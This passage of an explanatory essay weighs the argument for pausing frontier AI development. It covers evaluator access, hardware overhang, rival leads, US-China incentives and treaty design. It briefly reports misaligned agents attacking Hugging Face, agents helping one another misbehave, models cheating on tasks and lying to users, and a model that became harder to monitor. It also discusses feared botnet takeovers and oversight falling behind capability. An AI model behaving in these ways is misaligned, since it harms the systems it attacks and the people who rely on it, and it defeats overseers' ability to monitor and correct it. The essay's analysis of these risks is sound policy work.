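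Conversations with employees are the most disputed part of the programme. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who isn't on the list therefore couldn't discuss a suspicion that managers had ended a pause too early without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi concludes that the programme does not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised.

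OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The objection is still sound, because an employee who has to wait for permission to talk to most colleagues and can't read their messages would struggle to do most jobs.

Neither company has given evaluators formal power to stop a training run or keep one stopped. METR's staff at Anthropic are best placed to report whether the company meets its own standard before it begins pretraining in January. To do that well, they would need to know the standard before the decision and publish their view soon enough for someone to object.

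## The argument for pausing when oversight lags, premise by premise

The case for a pause combines claims about technology, research, rivalry and cost, and someone can accept most of them and still oppose pausing. It has five premises:

1. A capable model that people cannot oversee could do catastrophic harm.
2. Oversight is behind capability and will not catch up unaided.
3. People would use the time gained to close the gap.
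4. Neither rivals nor stored-up hardware would cancel the gain.
5. The gain outweighs the benefits of AI that a pause would delay.

The case for a pause doesn't require certainty about all five premises. Under the rule for false alarms, a developer that considers a disaster 50 times as bad as a needless pause should pause once the probability of danger exceeds about 2%, assuming a pause would certainly prevent the disaster. If a pause has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, the threshold rises to about 17%. People who take the danger seriously may therefore still oppose a pause because of doubts about research or rivals.

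### Could a model that people cannot oversee do catastrophic harm?

In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, as thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

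Such fears are common in the field. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5–10%, depending on the question's wording, and whose average was 15–20%. Building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting unprecedented disasters, so the survey is better evidence that the worry is widespread than that the estimates are accurate.

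The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that a later model will eventually be more intelligent than people.

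That doesn't fully answer Pinker's point about experiments, since a model that designs a biological virus still needs a laboratory to test it. But a model that attacks computers can run its experiments on computers, thousands of times a day. Pinker's objection is therefore stronger against stories of an all-knowing AI than against Amodei's botnet.

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He wants many competing AIs, with different companies' models checking one another, and says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. But the premise doesn't require extinction, since a lesser catastrophe could also justify a pause. In the July attack, hundreds of agents also helped one another misbehave, though they all belonged to OpenAI, so we don't know whether models from rival companies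 would check one another better.

### Will oversight catch up unaided?

The measurements of GPT-6 Astra, which behaved better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor, are some of the best evidence that oversight is falling behind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues add that developers haven't solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from talking models past their restrictions, or stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. They expect the hardest problems to appear only when models are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

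People inside the companies share some of this pessimism. OpenAI's Boaz Barak hopes that monitoring and well-aligned AIs can keep misaligned ones in check. But according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak expects people to lose control on the present path. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, denied that alignment lagged behind capabilities. She pointed out that training on human feedback had turned uncontrollable language models into helpful assistants. Her critics replied that this taught models to act like a nicer character without necessarily changing their goals. Astra's record partly supports each side. Its behaviour improved, but evidence about what produced that behaviour became harder to get.

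A more recent objection is that AI will do the alignment research itself. In an exchange quoted by thezvi in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander says a really good version of this approach has a better than 90% chance of working without a global pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side with a lead of 6 to 12 months to find a solution. thezvi's *The Curve Bends You* argues that alignment is one of the worst tasks to hand to an AI, because it touches everything else and each generation of AI researchers could amplify the mistakes of the last.

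AI agents have already corrected bad behaviour that people could measure, but nobody has shown that they can solve problems for which there is no reliable test. Alexander estimates the overall chance of disaster at 25%, partly because he doesn't expect companies to carry out the really good version of automated research. He supports a global pause if one can be arranged, so his optimism about automated research is not an argument against trying to arrange one.

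### Would people use the time to close the gap?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or hacking, so researchers had few examples of the failures they most wanted to prevent. He now describes models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He also wants the extra time for public debate about how people should use AI.

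Belrose argued that alignment research stalls without new models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, researchers had no general AI system to study, so they relied on theory, philosophical debate and toy experiments, most of which turned out to be irrelevant to modern AI. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

But as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and researchers could keep studying the models that already exist. Researchers can still learn from older models, since the 56 flawed models in *AuditBench*, published in 2026, came from an open model released in 2024. Nobody knows how many of these lessons will apply to much stronger models.

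In the invented example from earlier, capability C is 160 and grows by 15 points a year, while the safe level S is 150 and grows by 10. Suppose Belrose were right and S grew only when C did, by two thirds of a point for each point of C. A pause would then leave the gap at 10 points, however long it lasted. Pacing would not help either. If C grew at half its usual speed, it would take two years instead of one to reach 175, but the gap at that point would be 15 points either way.

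In that world, the only way to make the model at 175 safer is to get more oversight out of each new model, for instance by moving staff and compute to safety work. Pausing and pacing would only delay the danger, though someone who expects a catastrophe might still value the extra time.

Researchers can probably learn from existing models for a while before they run short of new lessons. If so, developers should stop, learn what they can, and then take a limited step before stopping again. PauseAI campaigns for a global pause, but its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls for a way to approve particular training runs, so that people can learn from larger systems if someone can assure their safety.

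Other critics think Amodei's "extra year or two" is far too short. Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project does not believe people are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. *We're not ready*, an older post about pausing, says that even decades might not be enough. On this view, a short pause would end before the research was finished.

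### Would stored-up hardware cancel the gain?

A pause in training doesn't stop chipmakers from improving their chips. PauseAI quotes Belrose's warning that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train far more powerful models almost immediately. This potential for a sudden jump is called a hardware overhang.

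At the same rate, chips would improve by about 3% in six weeks and 32% in a year. Hardware progress is therefore a minor objection to the pauses companies have tried so far, but a serious one to a decade-long pause. Companies can also stockpile chips and find better training methods during a pause, so the total overhang after a year could be much larger than 32%.

An overhang doesn't by itself make dangerous AI arrive sooner, because developers would have had the same chips on the same date without the pause. But people lose the gradual series of models in between, which would have let them find weaknesses in their oversight while the stakes were lower. PauseAI would therefore halt relevant hardware improvements too, and would not lift the pause until people knew how to build safe AI. It also wants to halt algorithmic improvements, but admits this is harder to enforce because software is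 harder to trace than hardware.

### A rival three months behind

Rodriguez explains that no company wants to slow down first because each week it holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference with Boeing's 737 Max. At Asilomar, scientists did much to keep the new DNA technology from advancing faster than safety research. Decades later, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations. The article concludes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to.

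Suppose the leading company in the invented example has a rival three months behind, at 156.25. Both can safely reach 150 today, and safety research raises that limit by 10 points a year for both, with or without new models.

| After one year | Leader's capability and gap | Rival's capability and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 175, gap of 15 | 171.25, gap of 11.25 |
| Only the leader pauses | 160, no gap | 171.25, gap of 11.25 |
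| Only the leader pauses, and the rival speeds up by a quarter | 160, no gap | 175, gap of 15 |
| Both pause | 160, no gap | 156.25, no gap |

If only the leader pauses and its closest rival is three months behind, the pause delays the world's most capable model by at most three months. A longer pause doesn't add to the delay, because the rival takes the lead after three months. If the leader's customers and staff move to the rival and help it progress 25% faster, the delay disappears within a year.

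Even if a careless rival keeps training, a pause by the leader still reduces the danger, because one company has a dangerous gap between capability and oversight instead of two. The rival's model would be just as dangerous if the leader continued. The rival's carelessness is a reason to continue only if staying ahead lets the leader protect people, for example by using its models to defend against the rival's or by setting standards that the rival has to follow.

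Carlsmith calls a pause "burning a lead" if it is shorter than the company's lead over its competitors, and "dropping out of the race" if it is longer. A company that drops out can keep publishing safety research, and would have more resources for it, but it has less influence on what the frontier companies do.

### China and the incentive to race

The United States leads China by slightly more than three months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause in other countries, one of them would probably catch up within a couple of years. According to thezvi's *AI #177 Part 2*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was within three points of the best American model on one broad index in July 2026, though thezvi presumed that this overstated its abilities.

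Theft could shorten the lead further. Christiano wants companies to pause progress in frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready. But he worries that if a company built a very powerful model and delayed using it, there's a good chance someone would steal the model or the methods behind it. Securing the weights is therefore part of making a pause work.

Amodei sees China as one of the main reasons not to stop, because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, keep the controls on chip exports, and seek cooperation with China on safety. Lifland replies that no American lead is long enough for the many years of slowdown he thinks are needed. He favours an immediate pause, partly to show China that the US is serious about a deal.

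Whether China would respond depends partly on its incentives. Carlsmith thinks it may be too pessimistic to describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones the two countries want.

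To see when a country should hold back, give its preferred order a value of 1, extinction 0 and its rival's order v. Suppose the compromise is halfway between the two orders:

value of rushing alone = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

value if neither rushes = 0.9 × (1 + v)/2

The second value is higher whenever v is above about 0.11. A government that thinks a world led by its rival would be at least an eighth as good as one it led itself should therefore go slowly if the rival does. If the rival rushes, and each side has an equal chance of winning, the government should rush too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so the game can end with both going slowly or both rushing. A public pause by one country could make the better outcome, in which both go slowly, more likely.

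If a government considers its rival's victory as bad as extinction, v is zero. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 and mutual restraint only 0.45, so the government faces a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith adds that a government may not believe in the danger, in which case it might race whatever anyone else does. The AI Futures plan would be hard to carry out if China's leaders saw the American pause only as a chance to get ahead.

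### Do the gains outweigh the delayed benefits?

Amodei has a personal reason to worry about delaying AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a pause delayed those cures by a year, people they could have saved would die.

Rodriguez replies that a pause on stronger models would take nothing away from anyone. People could keep using today's models, which she thinks could transform science and medicine on their own. That reduces the benefits lost to a pause, but some of the cures Amodei hopes for may still need stronger models. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also take the lost benefits seriously. They would first prepare the option to slow down, using measures that do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

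Carlsmith calculates that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. If the risk is 25%, as Alexander estimates, and a two-year pause would lower it to 20%, the reduction is 2.5 points a year, well above that range. Belrose put the risk of extinction from alignment failure at 1–2%. Even if a two-year pause removed all of that risk, the reduction would be 0.5 to 1 point a year. That is within Carlsmith's range, so whether the pause was worthwhile would depend on if one counts individual deaths or the future of civilisation.

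Another objection is that a pause would end investment permanently. Investors pay for chips and data centres because they expect revenue from future models, and an open-ended halt would remove that expectation. Staff would find other work, and the public might come to see AI research as taboo. According to PauseAI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has a related worry that people might one day restrict AI too much. Humanity would then lose the benefits of AI and have to face other dangers without its help.

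Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market in November 2026, after both it and OpenAI had halted work over the summer. This is some evidence that short voluntary halts don't frighten investors away, but it's little evidence of how they would react to a halt imposed by governments with no end date. PauseAI proposes stating the conditions for resuming in advance and restricting only the largest general models. But it wants development to resume when building "provably safe AI" becomes possible, and nobody knows whether it ever will, so a pause on those terms could be permanent even if its supporters didn't intend that.

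### What an international agreement would involve

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what a long global halt might require. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier training-compute example would use 12 times the upper limit. Among open models, DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit and gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

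The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to check how owners use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement, which could last for decades, would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make a small training run dangerous.

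Scher and colleagues acknowledge that pausing would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, put sensitive information at risk, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They consider the alternative worse, because even a 10% chance of extinction is a far higher risk than people accept from nuclear power. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will to pause.

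Carlsmith shares the worry about authoritarian rule. An agreement that still allows safety research needs somebody to decide which research may go ahead, and this could concentrate power over AI among very few people. He thinks restraint could also cede ground to authoritarian states, cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, or build up an overhang that reaches society all at once. He wants people to "build the brakes", or prepare the option to slow down, but he accepts that the available forms of restraint could do more harm than good even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.

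Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a global pause worked, because she thought such a pause would very likely need a form of global government. She put the risk from failed alignment at only 1–2%, so pausing looked much more dangerous to her than continuing. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 25% or more could accept her estimate of tyranny and find the choice much closer, especially since people can sometimes recover from tyranny.

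Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes the link with tyranny. It defends Plan A, a proposed deal in which chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and either the US or China could eventually halt the chips remotely. The article compares this to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which also require registration and inspection at every stage. The comparison is persuasive for chips, which come from a few factories and mostly go to large companies, but less so for MIRI's limits on research, because an algorithm can spread in a document or in someone's memory.

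Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI doubt that a treaty will happen, partly because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict that Trump and Xi will act only after an AI incident kills many people. Jeremie Harris warns that the US doesn't yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. If they are right, verification is the most useful thing to work on now, so that it is ready when leaders want it. That fits the July letter from company employees, who asked for tools to slow progress rather than for an immediate slowdown.

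### Stopping now, even alone

Häggström thinks a company should stop without waiting for a treaty. He considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever rivals do, so his argument doesn't need the premise about rivals. A company that stopped would no longer be causing the catastrophe, even if it failed to prevent it.

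Critics call this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a name Alexander coined in an essay against it, which thezvi summarises. Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants some of the companies at the frontier, and some of their staff, to care about alignment. He argues that if all of those companies and staff stopped or resigned, the least careful developers would build superintelligence without them. thezvi agrees that it makes sense to prepare for both outcomes, but rejects the argument that building something dangerous is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. He also thinks resignations help both plans, because they alert the public.

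Some evidence supports that last point. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that the companies were racing to build something that could destroy humanity, he received national news coverage, and the heads of several laboratories called for pacing the same week. According to Noahpinion, his resignation is what finally reached the wider public, but the Hugging Face attack was also recent, so nobody can say how much of the response was due to him. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, reports that by November Representative Yassamin Ansari was calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

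In the example with the rival, the benefit of stopping depends heavily on raising awareness. The leader's decision to stop delays the frontier by three months on its own, but could delay it by years if it persuades the rival or the government to act. If nobody follows, the world loses the influence of a company that cared enough to stop.

### Where pausing, pacing and reallocation part ways

The arguments for all three measures share the premises that capable models could be dangerous and that oversight needs help to catch up, but their other premises differ.

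| Measure | What researchers must be able to do | What rivals must do | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Make progress by studying existing models | Pause too, if it lasts longer than the lead | Stronger models for the length of the pause |
| Pacing | Make progress faster than slowed capability growth | Slow down too, once the lead is gone | Some of the growth in capability |
| Moving resources from customers to safety | Put extra people and compute to good use | Nothing, unless lost revenue costs the company its lead | Some of today's AI services |

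Pacing also uses up a lead, but more slowly than pausing. In the invented example, if the leader cut its growth from 15 points a year to 11.25, its rival would draw level after a year. Moving resources from customers to safety is the easiest measure for a single company to justify, but it can't close the gap between capability and oversight if safety research is already moving as fast as it can.

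Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the research will take. Even if a year or two is enough, that is longer than the six months or so that Scher and colleagues think an American pause would allow, so Amodei's plan requires either a longer lead, perhaps through export controls, or some restraint from China. If the research takes many years, an agreement with China becomes essential. MIRI shares Lifland's longer estimate and is willing to wait for decades. Christiano would resume only once companies were ready in both security and alignment, so the length of his pause would depend on how quickly they got there.

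If Belrose's premises are right, a pause would do little good even if everyone joined, because research would stall and enforcement would be dangerous. But it would still make sense to shift more effort to safety while capability keeps growing. Her view would be much harder to defend if researchers studied the same frontier models for a year and kept getting better at finding their flaws. If they stopped making progress after a few months, advocates of a long pause would have to explain what more time would achieve.
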